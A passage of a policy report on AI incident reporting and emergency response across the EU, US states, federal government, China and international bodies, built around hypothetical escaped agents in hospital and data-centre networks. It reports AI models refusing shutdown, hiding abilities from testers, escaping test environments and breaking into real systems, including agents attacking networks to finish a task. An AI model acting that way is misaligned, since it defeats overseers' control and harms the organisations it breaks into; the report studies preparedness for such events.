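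New York is also better prepared to receive reports. A new office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will handle them, and large frontier developers will share its running costs. Each of these companies must file a statement naming a primary, secondary and tertiary contact for inquiries from the office or other government bodies. This is a first step toward the contact list that researchers have repeatedly called for, although the act does not require the contacts to be available at night. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

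Still, the office will be able to do little during an incident. California's legislators wrote that timely reporting enables the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". New York's version of this finding includes only "monitor effectively". The office can write further rules, including on what companies report after an incident, so it could later ask for more detail.

Illinois has a measure of its own, SB 315.

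### Who would lead in Washington

Congress has not passed a federal counterpart to these state laws, and no federal law clearly puts one agency in charge of an AI emergency. Under a 2016 presidential directive on serious cyberattacks, the FBI leads the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security helps the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence. This arrangement would work fairly well if an AI agent broke into an American hospital's computers, since the hospital would need the same help whether the intruder was a person or a program. It would not fit a case in which a model deceived its developer but stayed on the developer's own computers.

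The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, is the American counterpart of an AI safety institute. Its experts can test models, but its work with companies has relied on voluntary agreements, and it is not in charge of emergency response.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, has a short passage on incident response. Under the plan, the government's standards agency would work with industry so that response teams have standards, procedures and equipment suited to AI. The cybersecurity agency CISA would revise its playbooks so that security officers in federal agencies consult their AI specialists and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The plan also proposes a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where operators of critical infrastructure would share information about threats to AI security. These changes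 are sensible, but they treat an AI incident mostly as a new kind of cyberattack. The plan does not require developers to report anything, and it does not specify who could order a company to stop a model.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, did not create such an authority either. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for artificial intelligence and does not imply superhuman ability. The accord, which the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), is voluntary. Its main elements are internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor might find weak controls before an accident, but it is not a duty officer, and the accord sets no legal penalty for a company that breaks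 its promise.

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). As director of national intelligence, Clayton is close to the agencies that would notice a foreign threat first, which could help if a hostile state stole a model's weights. He would be further from the regulators and emergency services that deal with companies and victims. The appointment gives foreign governments a person to contact, but requiring private companies to report incidents would take a statute.

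The federal government can intervene even without a plan. In June 2026 it used emergency power, separate from the state reporting laws, to briefly restrict access to one company's models, Anthropic's. But when officials use this power case by case, developers have little idea what would trigger it, and other countries have no assurance that anyone will warn them. For example, a hospital abroad that depended on a restricted model might first learn of the decision when its software stopped working.

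The state laws are also vulnerable to federal action. An executive order cannot repeal them by itself, but SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it. Both states let their offices accept reporting under an equivalent federal rule in place of reporting under state law. New York would then still require a copy of each report, but California would not, so California's emergency office might not learn of incidents in the state.

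| Regime | Trigger | Deadline for first report | Recipient | What the recipient may order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, models with systemic risk (Article 55 and the code) | Death or other serious harm, infrastructure disruption, serious cyber breach or stolen weights | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after the company learns that its model was involved | AI Office; national authorities where applicable | Information, evaluation, risk reduction; restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines |
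| EU, high-risk products (Article 73) | Death or other serious harm, infrastructure disruption, breach of fundamental-rights rules | At most 2, 10 or 15 days | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened, which tells the Commission | Product-safety measures, within seven days of the report |
| California, SB 53 | Injury from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, dangerous deception | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority in the 24-hour case | Nothing under SB 53; the attorney general may seek penalties |
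| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Office in the Department of Financial Services; another suitable authority in the 24-hour case | Further reporting rules and small daily fines for missing statements; the attorney general may seek larger penalties |
| United States, federal | No general reporting duty | None | No designated office | Case-by-case powers, as in June 2026 |

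### Telling another country

The EU does the most to move incident information across borders. A national authority that learns of a serious incident with a high-risk product must notify the Commission, and reports of incidents with the most advanced models normally go directly to the AI Office. A report from one member state can therefore reach officials responsible for the whole EU.

The duty does not extend outside the EU, and Article 73 does not mention other countries. Under Article 78, on confidentiality, the Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators, but only if the two sides have already negotiated an arrangement to protect it. The experts behind the code's safety chapter pointed out that the AI Office would receive unique information about risks and urged it to work much more closely with other jurisdictions.

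California's attorney general or emergency office may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and national security. The law doesn't include foreign governments among the recipients. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The act doesn't define that phrase, so it could perhaps include a foreign regulator, but the office doesn't have to read it that way.

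The 24-hour rules in both states could be read more broadly, to include warnings to foreign authorities, because they require a developer to warn an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident". If a model were about to cause deaths in a Belgian hospital, the appropriate authority might well be Belgian. Even then, the company would give the warning, and its lawyers would have to agree with this reading within a day.

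If the injured patient were in Nairobi instead, the developer might file reports in California and New York, and possibly in the European Union, since the code does not explicitly limit where an incident must happen. Kenya would have no right to receive any of them. California could send its report to the US federal government, which could then tell Kenya, but neither would be required to. The reports would also be confidential, so Kenyan officials could not look them up. The developer might be the only party that knew what every authority had received.

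Secrecy is again the main argument for leaving these decisions to officials, since a detailed report could reveal a security hole that other attackers might use. But a first warning needs little of that detail. Belgium or Kenya would mainly need to know that an AI agent was out of control, which networks it had reached and whom to call. The company could describe its model only to its own regulator.

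## China's emergency planning for AI

The Chinese government added AI to a monitoring list in its national emergency plan in 2025. Official guidance has discussed loss of control over AI since 2024, but most of what officials have written about it is advice. The binding rules mainly concern damaged networks and harmful content. For example, a hospital must report a serious network failure to the authorities within hours, whether or not anyone suspects an AI system caused it.

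### One mention in the national plan

In February 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a new National Emergency Response Plan to replace the one from 2005. Ministries, local governments and companies write their own plans under it.

AI appears in it once, as "AI safety", at the end of a list of areas that officials must monitor for early signs of trouble. The list also includes the weather, earthquakes, infectious diseases, plant pests and unusual financial movements. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the entry could refer to a system that is out of human control, a hacked one, or both.

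The plan sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to public order. This classification does not include AI. Cybersecurity incidents count as accidents, along with factory and nuclear accidents, so officials would probably treat an AI emergency as a cybersecurity incident unless its effects better fit another type of emergency.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, most of whose authors work at Chinese universities, treats the entry as evidence that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. The entry is weak evidence of this, because the list is broad enough to include plant pests. A better sign is that President Xi Jinping called for systems for AI monitoring, early warning and emergency response at a Politburo study session in April 2025.

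Some parts of the plan that don't mention AI would suit AI emergencies well. The plan defines an emergency as a sudden event that causes or may cause serious harm to society. The same definition appears in the Emergency Response Law, a binding statute revised in 2024. An escaped AI agent that hasn't harmed anyone could therefore qualify. Officials must immediately report even minor events that could become major emergencies. They should also raise the response level decisively for extreme events that are unlikely but very dangerous. These instructions leave a lot to the judgement of the officials handling the event.

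### Deadlines in hours

The most demanding rules cover the reporting of cybersecurity incidents. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released them on 11 September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November (CMS, *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents*, 2025). They apply to anyone who builds or operates a network in China or provides services through one (China Law Library, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, translation). PwC's *China's cyber reporting rule pushes limits of response readiness* (2026) gives deadlines of one to four hours for more serious incidents, with penalties for failing to comply, and ranks the rules among the strictest in the world.

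The law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarises the definition of an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and applications in them, and has negative effects on the nation, society and the economy. The cause can be an attack, a software defect, a human mistake or a natural disaster. A hospital in Chengdu can therefore report an incident without first finding out whether an AI agent is in its system, which is an advantage over the European rules for models.

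The measures are less useful when the developer is Chinese and the victim is abroad. Suppose an agent escapes from a test in Beijing and locks a Nairobi hospital out of its records. "The nation" in the definition most naturally means China, so the developer could argue that it had nothing to report unless the agent had also damaged a network in China.

Chinese emergency rules generally use four grades of severity: especially major, major, relatively major and ordinary. A draft guide to grading cybersecurity incidents from December 2023 gives an idea of the scale, though the final thresholds may differ. An incident would normally reach the top grade if it did any of the following:

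- shut down critical information infrastructure completely for six hours;
- disrupted the water, power, fuel, heating or transport of more than 10 million people;
- leaked the personal data of more than 100 million people;
- caused direct losses of more than 100 million yuan, about $14 million.

The draft grades harmful content on the same scale. If hackers altered a major website and the illegal material they posted got a million views, the incident would also be in the top grade. A single hospital left without laboratory results would normally rank far lower.

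### The Cybersecurity Law and the guide for generative AI

China's legislature amended its binding 2016 Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The law now refers to monitoring and assessing AI risks and to security oversight of AI, and it encourages using AI to defend networks. The passage on AI describes what the state will do and sets no emergency duties for developers, though regulators could cite it when they write more detailed rules.

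The emergency guide for generative AI services has more practical detail but no legal force. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a draft on 18 December 2024 and allowed 13 days for comments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide* (2024). It issued the final version in September 2025. The guide advises companies that offer services such as chatbots to prepare for incidents, monitor for them, respond, and review their response afterwards. It also recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

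According to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), the guide has ten categories of incident, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks. An incident's severity depends partly on the importance of the affected service and data and on the business losses. The categories come from an existing national standard that officials did not design for self-copying agents, so a company whose agent had copied itself would have to fit the incident into that scheme. The guide would be easier to use if somebody tampered with a shopping chatbot and made it send customers illegal material. The company could grade the incident, take the chatbot offline and fix it.

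### Three versions of the governance framework

Loss of control features most clearly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 first released in September 2024. TC260 published the second version with China's national computer emergency response centre. Both bodies are under the Cyberspace Administration, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The framework is non-binding guidance for everyone who builds, sells or uses AI.

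The first version warned that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added that this might follow a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Version 2.0 also made preventing loss of control a governing principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website then explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

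TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published a year after the previous version, treats loss of control less as a future problem. It cites reports of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test and into real systems. A new passage describes an agent that decides by itself to attack a network to finish a legitimate task, and says this could cause large cybersecurity incidents without warning. This scenario is very similar to the hospital case.

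Under the framework's principle on loss of control, China should work towards a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response that keeps AI under human control. The Carnegie Endowment suggested in 2025 that the framework might preview later standards and regulations, and it has begun to do so for AI agents.

### What officials did about agents in 2026

The first test was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that many Chinese technology companies and local governments adopted early in the year. The national emergency response centre warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete a user's emails or important production data. Regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor the agent in real time and stop any abnormal behaviour. The restrictions applied to users, which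 made sense for a program anyone can download. The episode suggests Chinese regulators can act quickly on a warning, at least inside organisations the state controls.

In May the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines for AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The risks listed include "operational loss of control" and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). It is unclear how strictly the agencies will enforce the guidelines. According to a longer version of the Reuters report, published in The Standard, China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety.

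| Text | Does it bind, and whom? | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| National Emergency Response Plan (2025) | Yes: party and government bodies, and organisations where an emergency happens | Emergencies of every kind; AI only as something to monitor |
| Incident-reporting measures (2025) | Yes: network operators and service providers in China | Cyberattacks and network failures |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (2025) | Yes, but its AI passage sets no emergency duties for developers | Cybersecurity |
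| Emergency guide for generative AI (2025) | No; written for service providers | Harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) and 3.0 (2026) | No; addressed to developers, providers and users | All three, including loss of control |
| Guidelines on agents (2026) | Unclear; addressed to developers | Security flaws and loss of control |

### Who would take charge

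Under the national plan, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Office coordinates the response to cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents. This office is the party name for the Cyberspace Administration, which also receives incident reports and oversees the AI guidance. The same agency would therefore lead the response to an AI agent in a hospital network.

The agency in charge would depend on the type of AI emergency. If criminals used a model to plan an attack on a crowd, the Ministry of Public Security would take charge. If a model helped someone make a dangerous virus, the National Health Commission would coordinate the medical side. For the most serious emergencies, the party leadership and the State Council can set up a national command that includes military officials. A provincial government normally runs the response to a major emergency, and provinces can respond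 jointly if it crosses their borders. If an AI agent were moving between data centres in Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, bringing in the national command immediately would probably be better than relying on a joint provincial response.

When these bodies issue a warning, governments can close areas and suspend business, production and transport. During an emergency, governments can also requisition property. No passage mentions switching off an AI model, but an official could probably treat that as suspending a business. Neither the European Commission nor California's emergency office can act so directly.

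The plan also requires each level of government to budget for emergencies, and the bodies that write emergency plans must schedule and hold regular drills. These rules apply to emergencies in general, so a city could meet the drill requirement with yearly flood drills alone.

### China's proposals abroad

Within China, emergency reports can go from a village up to the State Council. The national emergency plan has no equivalent channel for notifying foreign governments and only encourages exchanges with emergency teams abroad. It expects officials to hold a first press conference within 24 hours of a major emergency, so other countries might learn of one that way. The World Health Organization has the right to ask governments about disease outbreaks, but no international body has that right for runaway AI agents.

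China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, called on countries to share information about AI risks and threats and to develop emergency responses. It did not specify contact points or deadlines. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Under Framework 3.0, the organisation would be used to align countries' strategies, rules and technical standards. This could help governments agree on what an incident is, but it is separate from receiving and relaying emergency calls at night. China also agreed an AI incident channel with the United States in September 2026.

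Officials and state media have also argued more broadly for cooperation. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Sun Jing of the state news agency Xinhua argued in a commentary, *从一次"救场"看AI安全治理之道* (2026), that developers should build risk warnings and emergency response into every stage of their work. Sun also noted that Hugging Face had investigated the break-in with a Chinese open-weight model because the safeguards on the closed models it tried first had blocked its requests.

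The same officials also see AI as a contest. Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration warned in September 2026 about models that break out of tests into real systems, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. She also accused some countries of publishing misleading test reports to discredit foreign AI models. In August a model from the Chinese company Moonshot got past the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. If the institute had to warn Beijing about a Chinese model doing damage, officials who expected foreign tests to be propaganda might lose hours deciding whether to believe the warning.

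| Question | China's arrangements |
|---|---|
| What triggers action? | Actual or possible serious harm, whatever the cause; no separate trigger for AI |
| Who tells whom? | Network operators tell the authorities; lower levels of government tell higher ones |
| How fast? | One to four hours for more serious network incidents; at once if an event could become a major emergency |
| Who may order what? | Governments may suspend business, close areas and requisition property |
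| What crosses borders? | Nothing by domestic duty; China proposes sharing information on threats |
| Funded, rehearsed, enforced? | Budgets and drills for emergencies in general; penalties for breaking the incident-reporting rules |

### Does China already have the authority the scientists wanted?

The Venice signatories asked each state for an authority that could detect and respond to AI incidents. Few people claim outright that China has one, but several analysts give reasons to think it does. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, by James Zhang of Tsinghua University and his co-authors, describes an established emergency system with clear responsibilities that can mobilise resources quickly. Providers of generative AI that could sway public opinion must already register with regulators and pass a security assessment before release, so officials have something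 like the list of companies that the Venice signatories wanted. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that the planned standard for agents would be the first of its kind in the world.

The opposite reading is that China has added AI to general-purpose rules that are mainly about other things. The consultancy Trivium China titled its note on the emergency guide *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025), though it acknowledged that the guide also covers other risks. Zhang and his co-authors partly agree, finding that current measures mostly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes. They also cite Zou and colleagues, who identified content safety as the common thread in China's AI regulations. Xue Lan, who chairs the national expert committee on AI governance and signed the Venice statement, and two co-authors have argued that bureaucratic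 regulators are inherently limited in their ability to respond to rapid technological change.

Official priorities give this reading some support. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a list of six AI risks that began with political security. The list, summarised in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, also includes cyberattacks, leaks of secrets and changes in warfare. It does not include loss of control, even though the leading AI companies had spent the summer investigating escaped agents. Chen asked for a platform to supervise AI safety and for better early warning, which suggests that he considers the present system incomplete. TC260 apparently does too, since Framework 3.0 still treats an emergency response system as something to build.

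China has strong capacity to respond to an AI emergency but is less prepared for loss of control. It has a lead agency, reporting deadlines in hours and the power to shut businesses down, which is more than most governments could use in the first hours of an AI emergency. However, the agency may not know much about the models. Concordia AI found that only 3 of 13 Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations. The registration rules cover services for the public, so they would probably miss an agent that a company was still testing internally.

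Zhang and his co-authors recommend that regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to safeguards at set levels of capability. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have already published a voluntary version, with "yellow lines" that give early warning before a model reaches a red line. These measures would give officials better warning, but Zhang and his co-authors liken them more to fire-resistant building codes than to fire escapes.

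The government could write the missing response plan without a new law. The national plan leaves the exact conditions for a national response to specialised plans, and the Cyberspace Administration could draft one for AI. To be useful in the Nairobi case, the AI plan would have to require developers to report agents that escape during the developers' own tests, including agents that cause damage abroad. It would also have to name the official who would telephone Kenya.

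## International bodies that collect incident reports or connect safety institutes

No international office takes warnings about AI emergencies, as the IAEA does for nuclear accidents and the WHO does for epidemics. A government that wanted to warn another about an escaped AI agent would have to find the right contact there itself. The Venice signatories wanted a body that would bring national AI safety authorities together. A network of AI safety institutes, the OECD and the United Nations already do part of that work.

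South Korea belongs to all three. If a Korean official learned at 2 a.m. that an AI agent was copying itself between servers in a Busan data centre, and that its foreign developer couldn't stop it, she would have a fair chance of reaching somebody, because it would be 5 p.m. in London, 6 p.m. in Paris and noon in New York.

### The network of safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is the closest match to the proposal in the Venice statement, since its members are the government offices that test advanced AI. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. China has never been a member.

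The founding mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) sets out four kinds of work: research, testing, guidance on how to interpret tests, and helping other countries take part. It qualifies each with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member promised to share any particular result. The statement does not cover incidents or emergencies.

The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Britain became its coordinator, according to the British government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out "safety", as do the current names of the British and American institutes.

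Most of the network's work is technical. Japan's AI Safety Institute has published reports on two joint testing exercises from 2025, one on evaluating models in different languages and the other on evaluating agents. In San Diego, members agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but the AI Security Institute in London listed how to do this as an open question. NIST, the American standards agency, published the same points of agreement in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, so the United States was still taking part. Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best-practice guide, as described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide (NAAIMES, 2026) is for third-party evaluators,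 the outside organisations that test AI systems for governments and businesses.

Our Korean official would call the British institute, which coordinates the network and is probably her best option. Its staff have tested many of the leading models and might recognise the agent's behaviour. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chairman in September that the institute talked to developers daily, so it might also know which engineer to wake. But any help would be voluntary. The network has no rules about who answers at night, whether the coordinator must pass a report to the other members, or how confidential the report would be. The institute can't order a developer to do anything.

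The call might then go to the American member, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October 2026, it and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for cases where agents act without instruction during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices advise developers to shut down the unwanted behaviour, confirm that they have contained the agent before it resumes work, and notify the government.

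An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release, but the center doesn't lead this work either. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead it, while the center's parent agency is only consulted. A message from Seoul would therefore have to reach another part of the American government before anyone could act on it.

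### The block on British testing

In September 2026 the British institute temporarily lost early access to some of the models it would need to understand in an emergency. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but it could not test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September. De Zoete said Anthropic had not given access to any organisation outside the United States.

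Three weeks later, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. An unnamed senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", which seems inconsistent with the British tests of Astra.

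Accounts of the Mythos case differ. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the loss of access to the White House request, but ITPro treats Anthropic's refusal as a separate, earlier event. The government may have already expressed its wishes privately. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites an earlier Bloomberg report that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

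The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its decision after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The next day Narayan confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The access still depends on voluntary agreements with the companies. When a reporter asked how long the access would last, Narayan said he was confident of testing the latest models but admitted that a country dependent on foreign technology can't assume any arrangement is permanent.

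The American position was not unreasonable. A government might want to find out what a powerful hacking model can do before even friendly foreign officials see it, and the United States seems to have asked for a delay rather than a permanent ban. But the coordinator of an international network could lose access to the newest models because one member asked companies to withhold them. If the agent in Busan were running on a model released during the block, the British institute might know little more about it than the Korean official did.

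### The OECD

The OECD has 38 member countries, including South Korea and the United States but not China or Kenya. It has no power over AI companies. It contributes mainly by helping countries describe AI incidents in the same way. Under its definitions, the agent in Busan would count as a hazard until it harmed somebody.

In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. The short mandatory list is sensible because an official in a hurry can complete it and leave the rest for later. If governments build the fields into their own forms, they can compare reports from different countries. The framework doesn't require anyone to file a report and sets no deadline.

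The OECD also runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards by scanning news articles. This is an easy way to follow trends, such as a rise in fraud using cloned voices, and it doesn't depend on companies' willingness to report. But it misses incidents that journalists haven't reported. The agent in Busan would appear there only after a newspaper had written about it, and it might have moved elsewhere by then.

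If a Korean official called the OECD in Paris, an analyst there could help her classify the event but would have no mandate to alert other countries. A better reporting form wouldn't remove the differences between collecting reports and responding to them. An analyst studying trends needs hundreds of complete reports and can wait for them, while a responder has to act on a single flawed report and needs to know which server to disconnect.

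Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises a session in New Delhi in February 2026 at which Eileen Donahoe, a former American ambassador, asked whether an international incident-response centre should be a priority. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, replied that coordinated transparency and incident reporting were the most important safety infrastructure to develop now, and that the OECD's common framework could evolve into such a centre. He also mentioned the reporting system of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative in which companies describe how they manage risks. That system collects information about precautions, so it wouldn't transmit warnings either.

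According to Digital Watch, the questions the session left open include a response centre's legal authority and governance. Digital Watch also describes a possible compromise in which companies could share near misses without legal or commercial penalties. This might bring in more reports, but it would be hard to offer internationally because the OECD can't guarantee that a California prosecutor won't use a company's report.

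Governments have shown only moderate interest. According to Tanner and colleagues, the G7 leaders discussed incident sharing at their June 2026 summit in Évian, but the summit's published texts did not mention the Hiroshima process.

### The United Nations

The UN's members include China, the United States, and the countries most likely to suffer from an AI system they had no part in building. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it.

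The panel has 40 members from all five of the UN's regional groups and a three-year remit. Yoshua Bengio, one of the convenors of the Venice meeting, chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. The members presented their first report in Geneva in July 2026. They estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. They also warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. That is a good argument for preparing in advance, but the co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they feared that doing so would politicise the panel's scientific work. Before its next annual report, the panel plans shorter briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work.

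The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) call it a "non-negotiating format" that lasts two days a year. The General Assembly gave it no new money from the regular budget, so it relies on voluntary contributions and existing staff. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet mandated any sessions after that.

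The most specific request on incidents came from Costa Rica, whose representative co-chaired the session on safety. She called for countries to make progress on shared terms, comparable risk categories and "interoperable incident reporting", meaning reports that officials in other countries can understand, before the 2027 session. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, she wanted countries to phase this in as their means allowed. These changes would help officials in a small country understand any warnings they received.

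The Dialogue is unlikely to go much further by itself. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, told the same session that it was not a top-down platform. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, and most other groups put safety first. Tanner and colleagues also report that some participants in a later discussion found the event abstract, while others saw it as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to influence AI rules.

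Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to produce a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" with six annexes. These include a common framework for testing advanced models and a mechanism to make national rules work together, but none provides an emergency procedure or contact point.

At noon in New York, she could try the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Its staff coordinate digital policy across the UN and could give her useful contacts, but they have no team to send or system for alerting other governments. Korea could also ask for an urgent meeting of the Security Council, which discussed AI on 23 September 2026. That would make sense if Korea suspected an attack by another state, but diplomats can't track down a missing copy of an AI agent, and either the United States or China could veto a resolution.

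| | Network of institutes (NAAIMES) | OECD | United Nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Research and shared methods of testing | Common definitions and reporting; a news-based monitor | Scientific assessment; an annual discussion |
| Members | Nine countries and the EU | 38 countries | 193 countries |
| US and China | US only | US only | Both |
| Money | No common budget announced; members fund their own institutes | Contributions to the OECD as a whole | No new regular funds for the Dialogue |
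| Response to a call tonight | Informal expert help from London | Advice on classifying the event | Referral to other offices, or a Security Council meeting |

### Who might take the calls

Most arguments for an emergency role concern the safety institutes. AI Safety Asia (2026), a Hong Kong organisation, argues that governments already know how to cooperate in a crisis, but that the people who evaluate AI lack working channels to one another. In its view, joint testing builds the trust that lets regulators "pick up the phone". This is plausible, because an engineer in Seoul who has spent weeks testing agents with a colleague in London will call that colleague first. However, the trust might not survive a change of staff, and it doesn't help countries outside the network.

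The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?*, written after the Geneva meeting, proposes that the safety institutes become shared public infrastructure. They would share information, develop common methods and help coordinate responses, with no central authority over them. This seems more realistic than creating a new agency, but the arrangement would still need someone on duty.

Policymakers, researchers and developers tried to go further at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron in Paris on 9 November 2026. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), they committed to sharing information, reporting incidents and creating early warning systems. They described rapid alerts as "essential" and wanted them to build on existing arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. The reports would cover "AI control incidents" and warning signs of serious harm, so they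 would include the agent in Busan even before it had hurt anyone.

The Paris text is much weaker on who would run this. The signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" and what its scope might be. They mentioned the network of institutes only as a way to make test results more comparable and accessible. Developers promised to be able to shut down models "within their control", which wouldn't help with an agent that had moved to someone else's servers. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text was too weak.

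Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatory states and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six states and ten companies. Of the network's ten members, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan are on the longer list of states. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta.

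American reluctance is the largest obstacle. President Trump has said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. But his administration does not oppose all reporting. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) mentions that his AI task force had just said developers must report security incidents. Those reports would presumably go to Washington, which would decide whether to tell Seoul. An international centre could therefore miss the most important incidents even if it received excellent reports from everywhere else.

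Sovereignty is a related objection, and other governments share it. The Paris signatories left safety standards to "competent national authorities". The objection is much stronger against a body that could order a shutdown than against a centre that only passed on warnings, which would take little power from anyone. The incident registry that scientists proposed in October would also require governments or companies to give up some control over what the public learns.

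Secrecy is harder to deal with because the American scheme for early access uses a classified process to decide which models it covers, and a warning could reveal that a model on the secret list exists. Officials could leave the model's name out of a first message, but they would probably want a lawyer to check the message, which takes time.

The objection that a new centre would duplicate existing work is partly right. Camelli and de Mooij cite a count of 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide in November 2025. National computer emergency teams already contact each other about cyberattacks, and the Korean official might do better to contact Korea's own team first. But none of the three bodies is responsible for matching a missing agent reported in one country with strange activity in another. A desk attached to an existing organisation would do this without much duplication.

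China's participation would also depend on which organisation was chosen. China is building its own institutions. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, and a state-affiliated Chinese institute launched an international model-testing initiative in Geneva. If the network of institutes handled emergencies for one group of countries and the Chinese organisation did so for another, a warning might still have to pass between Washington and Beijing.

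Britain may try to bridge this divide. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants "a single set of global principles and standards" for advanced AI and plans to make AI the main focus of Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of leading economies that includes both the United States and China. Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in the technology. The G20 has no permanent staff to take emergency calls, but in 2009, after the financial crisis, its leaders turned an informal forum of financial regulators into the Financial Stability Board, which has a permanent secretariat.

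## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and who was told

In 2026 AI agents from at least four companies got into the systems of real organisations without permission. Governments had no agreed way to warn one another about such events, so the companies did most of the notifying. Some victims heard within days and others after months.

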